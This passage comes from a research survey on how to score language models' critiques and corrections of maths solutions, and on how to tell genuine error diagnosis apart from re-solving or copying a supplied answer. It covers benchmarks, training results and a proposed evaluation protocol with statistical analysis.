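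3. The same model checks the correction without the reference solution, and the researchers discard the critique if it finds a fault.
4. The model trains on the remaining critiques, with only the problem and the candidate solution as input.

The third step was meant to remove critiques that approve every step and then reject the answer. But it checks only the correction, so a critique that approves the false step and then solves the problem from scratch could still pass. About half of the critiques remained. In a smaller experiment, skipping the check lowered a score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2.

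After training, the model corrected 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions without seeing a reference, up from 39.7%. On an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, its score rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. This gain is a little under half the gain on wrong solutions alone, roughly as expected if the training helped with wrong solutions and did little harm to right ones. On the model's own solutions, the gain was only 1.2 points.

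The most useful comparison is with critiques that the model wrote of the same solutions without a reference. The table gives average accuracy over the three settings above and the score for locating errors, which also requires a successful correction.

| Training material | Correct after critique (%) | Error-location score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Critiques written without a reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
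| Critiques written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Critiques written with the reference were therefore better training material, especially for finding errors. Without it, the model often approved wrong steps. Tang and colleagues also planted errors in correct solutions and had the model criticise those, but this lowered the first score to 49.0. The planted errors were mostly simple slips, unlike the mistakes in real solutions.

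The researchers used other models to estimate the reference answers, and a human check of 100 problems found about 85% of these answers correct. Some critiques must therefore have been written towards wrong answers, but the training still helped overall.

### When the teacher only scores

A third kind of training uses the known answer, but no text is written towards it. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher-and-student method that Qiu and Agarwal studied, the teacher sees the worked solution but only scores what the student writes. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

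If a student has written "8" in the tank problem, a teacher that knows the solution will favour a minus sign, which makes the student more likely to write one. The method therefore trains the student with much the same influence that trajectory anchoring tries to measure. Robert and Qader warn that a teacher with too much information can lead the student to memorise shortcuts it won't have during a test.

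Showing the teacher the solution often added little. In Qiu and Agarwal's main comparison, the teacher could reason at length while the student answered directly. After 100 updates, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4 (within the margin of error), 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points for the three model sizes. Most of the benefit evidently came from the teacher's more thorough reasoning.

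Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-1.7B in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* Training improved accuracy by 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, by 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 when it had a polished solution to the correct problem. The 1.3-point difference between having that solution and having no reference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

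However, showing the teacher the solution can help if training discounts the part of the teacher's preferences that comes only from the solution. When Qiu and Agarwal tested this, students finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while the standard method left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. Both teacher and student reasoned at length in this test, so the teacher would have had nothing to teach without the solution, and the gain must have depended on it.

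Qiu and Agarwal also trained students directly on corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each wrong attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher continued from the error, using the instruction and the worked solution, and the researchers kept continuations that were correct and self-contained. In different runs, they replaced a quarter, half or all of the standard training with these continuations.

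The students got better at predicting corrections for problems they hadn't trained on. But when they had to continue from an error without help, every version recovered less often than students given only the standard training. Replacing all of the standard training also lowered average accuracy on five competition tests from its level before training, by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 points for the 8B model.

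This is weak evidence against training on corrections in general, because the test used only 25 problems for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them without that training. The test does show that learning to predict a correction is different from learning to make one.

### What might reconcile the results

One difference is whether the text depends on something the trained model can't see. A critique such as "step 1 adds the leak instead of subtracting it" refers to the candidate solution, which stays in the prompt when the reference is removed. A solution that opens with "the answer is 20" states something the trained model has no way to know yet. This would explain why deleting the early answer helped so much, and why SCRIT's critiques remained useful without the reference.

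The instructions also differed. In SCRIT, the model has to study the reference and then check each step of the candidate, while under Lee and colleagues' harmful prompt it has to write reasoning that arrives at a given result. Lee and colleagues' comparison shows that a prompt's wording can matter much more than whether it includes the answer.

The reference was also more useful in SCRIT than in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-8B could already solve the problems in that experiment, and the researchers discarded every solution with a wrong answer, so showing the answer could only change how the model wrote the remaining solutions. In SCRIT, Qwen2.5-72B was much worse at criticising solutions, and the reference helped it avoid approving false steps. A critique written with the reference may have some bad habits and still teach a model more than a fluent one that approves a mistake.

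The amount and variety of training material may explain part of the contrast between SCRIT's results and Qiu and Agarwal's. SCRIT's error-location score had already risen to 40.2 with 10,000 critiques, or about 40 updates at the batch size Tang and colleagues report. Qiu and Agarwal used a similar number of updates, 48, but had corrections for only about 100 problems. The tasks also differed, since SCRIT's model was explicitly asked to criticise a solution, while Qiu and Agarwal's students had to notice an error and change course in the middle of their own work.

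These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. A direct test would apply Lee and colleagues' design to critiques. One model would criticise the same wrong solutions with and without the reference, and the researchers would keep only critiques that identify the step containing the error and explain it correctly. If models still learned more from critiques written with the reference, that advantage couldn't come from identifying more errors correctly. If the advantage disappeared, the reference had mainly helped by increasing the number of correct critiques.

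## How can a correction be scored so that re-solving and copying do not count?

The simplest rules for scoring a correction give full marks to any response that ends at the right answer. On the tank problem, re-solving, copying and back-fitting all end at 20 minutes. So does a response that finds the right step but gives the wrong reason: "Step 1 is wrong because it forgets the leak. 8 − 2 = 6, and 120 / 6 = 20." The candidate included the leak but added its rate to the inflow.

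The table shows how these four responses would fare under seven scoring rules. It assumes that each response also marks the candidate solution as wrong and one of its two steps as the error, since a test can ask for both.

| Scoring rule | Re-solving | Copying | Back-fitting | Wrong reason | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Scoring critiques |
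| Right final answer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Scoring corrections |
| Right final answer, and right step to within one | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Scoring critiques and corrections together |
| People judge the corrected solution | Passes | Depends on the marking rules | Fails | Passes | Scoring corrections |
| Only necessary changes, and every step valid | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Tried on computer programs |
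| Diagnosis helps a second solver, with the answer removed | May pass | Fails | May pass | Passes | Tried on hints and feedback |
| Diagnosis predicts the candidate's answer for new numbers | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Tried on pupils' mistakes |

The rules in the last three rows come from neighbouring tasks. Using them to mark written corrections in mathematics is still a proposal.

### Scoring the verdict

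In CriticBench, a test from 2024, a model analyses a solution and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". The critique counts as good if the verdict is right. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students in science and engineering read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B had written for 100 of the test's competition problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of these (26.0% of all critiques) were of low quality because they either missed the true error in a wrong solution or reported an error in a right one.

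The students rated another 14.6% as high-quality although the verdict was wrong. When the verdict was wrong, they checked only whether the critique contradicted itself, so a critique that consistently approved a wrong solution could count as high-quality. The 14.6% therefore doesn't mean that verdict matching rejects many good critiques.

### Scoring the corrected answer

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic to score a correction instead of a verdict. The model critiques a solution and then writes a corrected one, and it scores a point if the corrected solution has the right final answer. They reason that a good critique should lead to a better solution, but they admit that a model can "directly generate a new solution instead of critiquing the original one".

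To catch the shortcut, they wrote a prompt for a checking model, Qwen2.5-32B. It receives the question, the solution and the critique, and rejects the critique in either of two cases:

- The critique solves the problem first and criticises the solution afterwards.
- The critique names an error but then goes around it and gives a solution of its own.

Expert annotators read 100 critiques and found that 98% complied with the required format, so Tang and colleagues left the check out of the standard scoring. With only about two visible violations, the sample provides little evidence about whether the checking model can spot them.

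The check also depends on how much of its reasoning the model shows in the critique. A model that solves the tank problem in hidden reasoning, gets 20, and then criticises step 1 before writing its solution would pass. A model that openly works out 6 litres a minute, compares this with the candidate's 10 and then explains the mistake might fail, although its diagnosis is sound. The instructions also don't include checking whether the named error is real. For example, "Step 1 forgets the leak", followed by the right subtraction, has the required order and doesn't avoid the error it names.

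### Requiring the right step as well

Tang and colleagues' SCRIT trains a model on critiques written with a reference solution. They used a stricter version of the scoring in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first false step. For a faulty solution, the original scoring requires only the number of that step. Tang and colleagues also require a correction that works, because they found that a model could name the right step without understanding the mistake.

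One of these concerns a handshake problem whose answer is 12. The critique placed the error in step 2, as the human label did, but got the structure of the problem wrong, and its correction arrived at 22. The original rule counts this as a success and the joint rule counts it as a failure. The joint rule would also fail a model that explained a mistake correctly and then made an arithmetic error, so it measures diagnosis and solving together.

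Tang and colleagues relaxed the other half of the rule by also accepting a step next to the labelled one, since an error can spread over neighbouring steps. In one of their cases, a student finds a wrong pattern of remainders in step 3 and applies it in step 4, so either step is a reasonable choice. But the relaxed rule accepts any step in a two-step solution, such as the candidate's tank calculation. On the longer school problems that Srivatsa and colleagues used, it would more than double the success rate of random guessing.

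Even if the score requires an exact match on the step, a model can meet the two requirements separately by naming step 1 and then solving the problem from scratch. *MR-GSM8K*, by Zeng and colleagues, also marks the stated reason. Doing so here would expose the response that says the candidate forgot the leak, but a person or a model would have to judge the reason.

### Asking people to judge

Using human judges doesn't rule out re-solving or copying if they judge only the result. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to correct faulty mathematics questions and wrong answers, with and without being told the type of error. Two graduate annotators independently judged each corrected item, and an expert settled disagreements. A correction counted as successful if the resulting item was right, however the model had reached it. The table gives the success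 rates for wrong answers, in percent.

| Type of error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, told the type | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Calculation | 71.2 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Expression | 96.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

Naming the error type helped by at most 1.8 percentage points here, and by at most 4.7 when the fault was in the question. An older paper, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports that it improved average correction accuracy by 47.9% across eleven models, including some much weaker ones. A model that can solve most of the problems has less use for such a hint.

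Both models in *MathDebugger* corrected about 78% of the wrong answers, weighted by the number of answers of each error type. In a separate task, they named the right error type for only about 58%. Each must therefore have corrected at least a fifth of the answers without classifying the mistake correctly. This is consistent with the models re-solving the problems but doesn't prove it, because a model can understand a mistake and still call it a calculation error when it is labeled a logic error.

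### Keeping the candidate's sound steps

A correction should keep the steps before the mistake and change only the mistake and what depends on it. This rule can barely distinguish a repair from a fresh solution on the tank problem, because step 1 is false and step 2 depends on it, so both lines have to change. If the problem instead gave the volume as 0.12 cubic metres and the candidate first converted this to 120 litres, a repair would keep the conversion, change the addition to a subtraction and recalculate the time. A fresh solution that started from 8t − 2t = 120 would fail because it drops the correct conversion step.

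The rule must also require every remaining step to be valid. If it only counted changed lines, it would favor a correction that keeps 8 + 2 = 10 and replaces only the last line with "20 minutes", which is copying.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) applies the idea to computer programs, where this is easier. Fixing one line of a program changes every later result when the program runs, and automatic tests show whether the fix works. The researchers planted one to four single-line bugs in working programs, which gave them 5,751 test cases, and told models to fix each program with minimal edits. They score a repair by its precision:

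precision = lines edited that a successful fix needed / all lines edited

If a model fixes a one-line bug and rewrites nine other lines, its precision is 1/10. To avoid penalizing a reasonable but slightly longer fix, the rule allows up to two extra lines per bug if the fix needs them.

| Model | Programs that pass the tests (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 |
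| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look equally good when judged only by the tests, but more than half of the lines that GPT-5.1-Codex changed were unnecessary. Two newer models differed in the same way on a second set with larger bugs. GPT-5.5 passed the tests in 84.3% of cases with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%. Experienced programmers rated how targeted the repairs were, and their ratings largely agreed with the precision score (rank correlation 0.72).

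Low precision is weak evidence of re-solving in the strict sense. The researchers read a sample of repairs that fixed every bug but changed too much. About two thirds altered code that was already correct, and only 7.8% rewrote the whole program. High precision is also weak evidence of diagnosis, because it depends heavily on instructions. When the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, although its ability to find bugs can hardly have changed. A model could also achieve high precision by writing a fresh solution without showing it, comparing it with the candidate's and reporting only the differences.

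For mathematics, a minimal-edit score would therefore be most useful against back-fitting and copying. Srivatsa and colleagues already asked models to correct solutions with as few changes as possible, but they did not score the corrections on this.

### Giving the diagnosis to a second solver

If a diagnosis contains information beyond the final answer, it should help another model that hasn't been given that answer. We can test this by removing the final answer from the diagnosis, giving the rest to a second model with the problem and the candidate solution, and recording whether that model gets the problem right. A copied response to the tank problem fails because removing "20" leaves only the claim that the solution is wrong.

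In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) used a version of this test to filter hints for programming students. One student's program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same in both directions, but reversing the word also changed the original it was compared with, so the program accepted every word. GPT-4 explained the bug and wrote a short hint. GPT-3.5 then played the student and tried to repair the program using the explanation, and the system used GPT-3.5's performance to decide whether to release the hint. The system released hints for more than 70% of the faulty programs, and human experts judged about 95% of those hints to be good.

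Phung and colleagues found that GPT-4 made a worse simulated student than the weaker GPT-3.5, because it tended to fix the bug even when the explanation was wrong. The same would happen with the tank, which any current model can solve without help. The second solver has to be weak enough to need the diagnosis, and the score should be the difference that the diagnosis makes:

value of the diagnosis = P(solved with the diagnosis) − P(solved without it)

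If the second solver succeeds in 80% of attempts with the diagnosis and 30% without it, the value is 0.5. If the figures are 98% and 97%, we learn almost nothing about the diagnosis from the test.

The attempts without a diagnosis matter because much of the improvement can come from simply trying again. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had thirteen open models act both as teachers, who wrote feedback, and as students, who used it to try again. On olympiad mathematics, students gained an average of 20.7 percentage points over ten attempts without feedback, and 36.9 with the best teacher for each student. More than half of the apparent benefit of good teaching would therefore have come from trying again. The remaining 16 points probably overstate the benefit of feedback a little, because choosing the best of many teachers after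 seeing the results favors those who were lucky.

Cupiał and colleagues also found that gains varied more with the student than with the teacher. A diagnosis's score therefore depends partly on which second solver receives it, so anyone comparing two diagnoses should give both to the same solver, or preferably to several.

The diagnosis also must not reveal the answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that hints contained the final answer word for word in at most about 8% of cases with a smaller tutor model and about 2% with a larger one, despite instructions not to reveal it. Masking removes these answers, but not hints that only imply them. Retesting the second solver without the diagnosis can help detect copying. In *AdaTutor* (2026), a simulated student given the bare answer got 82.5% of problems right immediately, but only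 7.5% once the answer was removed. This drop was expected because the researchers had designed the student to keep its misconceptions in this condition, but it shows that gains from copying can almost disappear when the answer is gone.

Three of the unwanted responses could still pass on the tank problem. Re-solving leaves the line "the tank gains 6 litres a minute", which helps a second solver without identifying the candidate's mistake. A solver that follows instructions literally might follow the back-fitted instruction to add 8 to 12. The wrong reason passes too, since "you forgot the leak" also leads to 8 − 2.

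One possible control is to pair the diagnosis with a different wrong solution to the same problem, such as one that actually ignores the leak and gets 15 minutes. If the diagnosis helps the second solver just as much there, it is a general hint about the problem.

### Predicting the next mistake

The changed-number test requires a prediction of what the candidate would answer on a new problem. For a 180-litre tank with 9 litres a minute flowing in and 3 flowing out, the right diagnosis predicts 15 minutes, while "forgets the leak" predicts 20. Re-solving the problem gives only the true filling time, 30 minutes, which counts as wrong. This is the only rule in the table that rejects all four unwanted responses.

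Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) tested such predictions on a large scale in *MalruleLib*. They trace the idea to BUGGY, a system that Brown and Burton described in 1978, two years before *Repair Theory*. *MalruleLib* turns 101 documented misconceptions into programs that produce a pupil's wrong steps and wrong answer for any suitable numbers. Given one worked mistake, nine open models had to predict the same pupil's answer to another problem.

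In one example, the pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by adding 8 and 5. The next problem asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The model should answer 11, as the pupil would, and not √73.

| Task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7 |
| Predict the pupil's answer, same kind of problem with new numbers | 56.1 |
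| The same, with the pupil's steps shown | 64.6 |
| Predict the pupil's answer, differently worded problem | 40.5 |
| The same, with the pupil's steps shown | 46.5 |
| Apply a misconception described in words | 32.3 |

The tank test resembles the third row, since the candidate's steps are visible and only the numbers change. Changing the story too makes the task much harder and gives better evidence that the model understands the rule rather than just imitating a pattern. The gap between solving and predicting is less certain. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 67.3% of these school problems and one with 120 billion solved 65.0%, which suggests that unclear problems or strict answer matching lowered every model's score.

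In the last row, models usually failed to apply a misconception even when given a correct description of it, perhaps because their training favours right answers. This result matters most for scoring, because a second model asked to apply a written diagnosis to new numbers would often make the wrong prediction from a good diagnosis. It would be safer to ask for the candidate's faulty procedure as a formula, here volume / (inflow + leak), and let a program calculate the prediction.

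One new problem may not be enough. The meaningless formula "inflow plus twice the leak" gives 12 on the original tank and 15 on the new one, just as the real mistake does. They differ on a 200-litre tank with 7 litres in and 2 out, where the candidate's method gives about 22 minutes and the formula gives 11. Chen and colleagues likewise choose numbers that always reveal the misconception, such as subtraction digits that force the pupil to borrow.

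The test also needs a mistake that repeats. A candidate who writes 120 / 10 = 11 has probably made a one-off slip, and no formula can predict the next one. In *MathDebugger*, 232 of the 610 wrong answers contained calculation errors, though some of these may have come from a faulty method that would repeat. For one-off slips, a scorer has to fall back on checking whether the correction identifies and explains the false step.

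### Subtracting what the model can solve alone

Any score based on right answers needs to be compared with the model's score for solving the same problems without a candidate solution. RealCritic reports both. The table gives averages over its eight tests, in percent.

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting solutions by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 61.0 |
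| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 |

Tang and colleagues compare the right-hand column with 50%, because about half of the candidate solutions were already right and a model could score 50% by changing nothing. All six models did well by that standard, but four would have scored higher by ignoring the candidate solution and solving the problem themselves. o1-mini's lead is doubtful because it got only 68.1% on the school science questions when solving alone, while the other models got at least 86.7%. The scoring program may not have been able to read the format of its answers.

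A score above the solving score doesn't prove that a model can correct mistakes either, since the model may have kept right solutions that it couldn't have produced. The comparison should therefore use only wrong candidate solutions. If a model corrects a share c of them and solves a share s of the same problems in one fresh attempt, c − s measures the net effect of seeing the wrong solutions. A model that corrects 50% and solves 60% scores −10 points, which means that seeing the wrong solutions hurt more often than it helped. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the help on some problems may cancel out the harm on others.

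A model's solving score can't replace a test of diagnosis, although the two seem closely linked in recent evidence. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve problems and, separately, name the first false step in a given solution or say that there was none. GPT-5 diagnosed the given solution correctly for 50.2% of the grade-school problems it had solved and 16.1% of those it hadn't. On competition problems, the figures were 70.5% and 24.6%. The researchers warn that hard problems may cause failures in both solving and diagnosis.

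The gap could also come from a difference in the share of sound solutions. On the grade-school problems, GPT-5 recognised 97.1% of the sound solutions but named the labelled step in only 4.8% of the faulty ones, though a mismatch in step numbering may have lowered the second figure. Its overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on how many of the solutions were sound. If both rates were the same for solved and unsolved problems, a group with 49% sound solutions would score 50.2% and a group with 12% would score 16.1%. A difference like this in the share of sound solutions is plausible, because the models that wrote the solutions probably also failed the problems that GPT-5 failed. The 16.1% is also very uncertain, since GPT-5 failed only about ten of the 400 grade-school problems.

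Srivatsa and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only wrong solutions, and they found that whether a model solved a problem barely predicted whether it located the error in a wrong solution to it. *MathDebugger* similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which is tuned for solving, was 3 percentage points worse than the general Qwen2.5-72B at judging whether answers were right. A high solving score is therefore a reason to expect many right corrections, but it isn't evidence that they came from diagnosing the errors.

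## What would an evaluation that controls for the answer look like?

A strict scoring rule can reject a copied correction, but it can't show how much of a model's success came from the supplied answer. To measure that, researchers have to vary the supplied answer while keeping the solution the same. The protocol proposed below combines parts that each have a precedent. It starts from the design that Yeadon and colleagues used on physics solutions, and adds a one-bit signal, an answer to another problem and a test of corrections.

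### Three groups of solutions

The test needs three groups of step-by-step solutions:

- Wrong-answer items contain a false step and end at a wrong answer, like the candidate's 12 minutes for the tank.
- Right-answer items contain a false step but end at the right answer, like "12 minutes, plus 8 for the inflow".
- Sound items contain no false step.

Without right-answer items, a model that only compares final answers would look perfect.

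Right-answer items are also the hardest to find. Only 24 of the 237 physics solutions qualified, so at that rate, collecting 155 would require experts to label about 1,530 solutions. Weaker models probably produce more of these items. Researchers could also plant errors in sound solutions, but planted errors tend to be simpler than real ones, so their results should go in a separate column.

Labellers also need an example of how to choose the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues gave their labellers one in which a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution puts the height at 2R and the later steps use 2R consistently. The label is step 2, even though step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number.

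A small trial of the labelling is worth running. In one trial, six annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, but on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. The researchers also asked for the type of error, but dropped the question because about three quarters of those judgements fell into two categories.

### Seven versions of the prompt

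Every prompt contains the same problem, solution and instructions, and only the information about the answer changes. The model's task is to judge whether the solution contains a false step, identify the first one and give a reason. Each prompt starts a new conversation, which doesn't include the model's earlier verdicts. The table uses the tank solution whose final answer is 12 minutes.

| Condition | What the prompt adds | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
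|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Nothing | | |
| One-bit signal | "The final answer is wrong." | No answer | Knowing the outcome, with no value to aim for |
| Certified true answer | "The correct answer is 20 minutes." | One-bit signal | Having the value itself |
| Unverified answer | "A proposed answer, which may be wrong, is 20 minutes." | Certified true answer | Being told to trust the value |
| Matching false answer | "The correct answer is 12 minutes." | Certified true answer | Agreement between the reference and the conclusion |
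| Conflicting false answer | "The correct answer is 15 minutes." | Certified true answer | Disagreement with a sound solution, or a false target for a correction |
| Answer to another problem | "The answer to a different problem is 35 km." | No answer | Extra text that looks like an answer |

Only items with a wrong final answer need the one-bit signal. The signal tells the model that the solution is wrong, so the useful result is whether the model then finds the step with the error. On the other items, telling the model that the final answer is right would reveal the reference answer, because the solution already states it.

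The last prompt has to say that the answer belongs to a different problem, which Qiu and Agarwal's shuffled reference did not do. Otherwise, the control becomes another false reference. The model may ignore text labeled this way, but the control won't mislead it.

A conflicting false answer can come from another model's real mistake on the same question. When several such answers were available, Yeadon and colleagues chose by an order they had set before testing any model, so they couldn't pick the most persuasive one. This method favours questions that at least one model got wrong, which are probably harder than average.

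Researchers should test corrections in separate conversations, because rewriting a solution can reveal a mistake that the model would otherwise have missed. This test needs only solutions with wrong answers, each presented with no reference answer, with the certified true answer, and with a false answer. The false answer must differ from both the true answer and the candidate solution's answer. For example, if the true answer is 20 and the candidate's is 12, the false answer could be 15. If it were also 12, researchers couldn't tell whether a model that returned 12 was following the reference or leaving the solution unchanged.

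A model that helps write any of the prompts shouldn't see the labels. Flynt (2026) follows this rule in *GroundEval*, where a model words the questions for a test of AI agents.

### What to measure

Let W, R and S be the shares of wrong-answer, right-answer and sound items that the model flags in a given condition. Detection is good when W and R are high and S is low. Localisation is the share of faulty items for which the model names exactly the right step, calculated separately for wrong-answer and right-answer items. A faulty item that the model doesn't flag counts as a miss.

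An evaluation should score error localisation separately, because a model can judge most steps correctly and still often miss the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

Reference dependence is the change in the flag rate when a matching false answer replaces the true one:

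reference dependence = W(true answer) − W(matching false answer)

The difference in gains compares how much the true answer helps where the conclusion gives the error away with how much it helps where it doesn't:

difference in gains = [W(true answer) − W(no answer)] − [R(true answer) − R(no answer)]

If the reference only made a model more likely to flag any solution, both gains would rise together and the difference between them would stay near zero. For the physics solutions, the difference averaged 38.2 percentage points. The difference can also be small because a model already flags nearly every wrong-answer item without the reference, so researchers should publish the four flag rates as well.

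For corrections, the main measure is the share that end at the supplied false answer. Some would end there anyway, since a model could forget the leak by itself and get 15 minutes. The baseline is therefore the share that end at the same value when the prompt contains no answer:

pull = share ending at 15 (15 supplied) − share ending at 15 (no answer)

Even an automatic check of the final answer can be wrong. Qiu and Agarwal had model judges recheck a sample of continuations that an automatic checker had marked incorrect. The judges rated 16.4% to 64.6% of the unambiguous ones correct, depending on which model wrote them. A person should therefore check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected corrections.

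### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has 40 wrong-answer items, 20 right-answer items and 40 sound ones, and that Model A diagnoses errors while Model B mostly matches answers. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition and result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer: wrong-answer items flagged, of 40 | 32 | 40 |
| True answer: right-answer items flagged, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
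| True answer: sound items flagged, of 40 | 2 | 2 |
| **True answer: correct verdicts, of 100** | **82** | **82** |
| True answer: first false step named, of 60 | 36 | 9 |
| No answer: wrong-answer items flagged, of 40 | 30 | 14 |
| No answer: right-answer items flagged, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| No answer: sound items flagged, of 40 | 4 | 10 |
| **No answer: correct verdicts, of 100** | **78** | **50** |
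| Matching false answer: wrong-answer items flagged, of 40 | 28 | 4 |
| Conflicting false answer: sound items flagged, of 40 | 6 | 36 |
| Conflicting false answer: corrections that end at it, of 40 | 3 | 31 |
| No answer: corrections that end at the same value, of 40 | 1 | 2 |

With the true answer in the prompt, each model gives 82 correct verdicts. Each also flags 44 of the 60 faulty items, so their balanced accuracy is also the same.

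Changing the answer separates Model A from Model B. Model A's reference dependence is 80 − 70 = 10 points, and Model B's is 100 − 10 = 90. The difference in gains is (80 − 75) − (60 − 60) = 5 points for Model A and (100 − 35) − (20 − 30) = 75 for Model B. The pull on corrections is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points for Model A and 77.5 − 5 = 72.5 for Model B.

Checking whether the models could locate errors would have revealed Model B's weakness even without the false answers. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses a common measure called F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions passed and the share of faulty solutions whose first error is correctly located. Both models pass 95% of the sound solutions, but Model A locates the first error in 60% of the faulty ones and Model B in 15%, so their F1 scores are 0.74 and 0.26. F1 alone wouldn't show how many of Model A's 36 correct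 locations depended on the answer, so the no-answer run is still necessary.

Real models can fit neither description. Claude Fable 5 had high reference dependence on the physics solutions, although it could clearly check reasoning. A model that flags everything has low reference dependence but no skill. Reference dependence describes how a model uses a reference answer, so the no-answer condition is the better test of what it can do without one.

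### Analysing the results

Each solution appears in several conditions, so the analysis should compare the verdicts on the same solution. Suppose that for Model A, replacing the true answer with the matching false one changes five verdicts from flag to pass and one from pass to flag. The other 34 stay the same and don't indicate the direction of the effect. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, can be used to check whether a split of five to one could easily arise by chance.

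The exact version of the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.22. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction, gives 0.125. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version needs considerably more pairs to detect the same effect, so the mid-p version is the better choice. With either version, 40 items are too few to distinguish Model A's 10-point difference from zero. Model B's difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, with 36 changes in one direction and none in the other.

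Several solutions to one question aren't independent, because they share its difficulty and its reference answer. Treating them as independent can make the standard error much too small. In Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), grouping multiplied the standard error by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on how closely the grouped results were related.

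A bootstrap by question deals with the problem:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep all the solutions to each question drawn, including duplicates.
3. Recalculate every measure.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The range describes uncertainty about the questions. It doesn't say how an untested model would behave.

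Localisation also needs a correction for luck. If every solution in the invented example has ten steps, a model that flags 44 of the 60 faulty items and picks steps at random will find the right step in about 4.4 of them, or 7.3% of the 60. The chance-corrected skill score, (L − C) / (1 − C), is 0.57 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B. Counting a neighbouring step as correct doesn't necessarily make the test fairer. In the physics experiment, when models had no reference, this raised the average hit rate by 11.1 points but the rate expected by luck by 13.6. Models also tend to name early steps, so a stricter baseline would shuffle each model's own choices among the solutions instead of giving every step the same probability.

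Because models' replies vary from one run to the next, Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging its scores. In his illustration, two replies per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the randomness setting just to get steadier results, since that can change the behaviour under study.

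Some replies will contain no readable verdict. Leaving them out is risky if a false reference makes a model reason until it runs out of space, because the missing replies may be the most affected. In the physics experiment, Claude Fable 5 gave readable verdicts in both the true and the conflicting condition for only 38 of the 50 sound solutions. Among those 38, the flag rate rose by 65.8 percentage points. The rise over all 50 would be 50 points if none of the 12 missing verdicts changed, and 74 if all 12 changed from pass to flag. Researchers should report this range and the number of unreadable replies in each condition.

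With seven conditions, three groups and several models, some differences will look significant by chance. Researchers should choose one main comparison before running anything and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such a correction to every pair of models instead of only the pairs a user wants to report.

### How many solutions are enough?

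The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on the share of pairs that disagree, d. The documentation for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a formula from Connor (1987). For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, it is approximately

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

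With a difference of 10 points and disagreement in 20% of pairs, this gives

n = [1.96 √0.20 + 0.84 √0.19]² / 0.01 ≈ 155.

About 31 of the 155 pairs would then disagree, with 23 changing in one direction and 8 in the other. Other assumptions give very different numbers.

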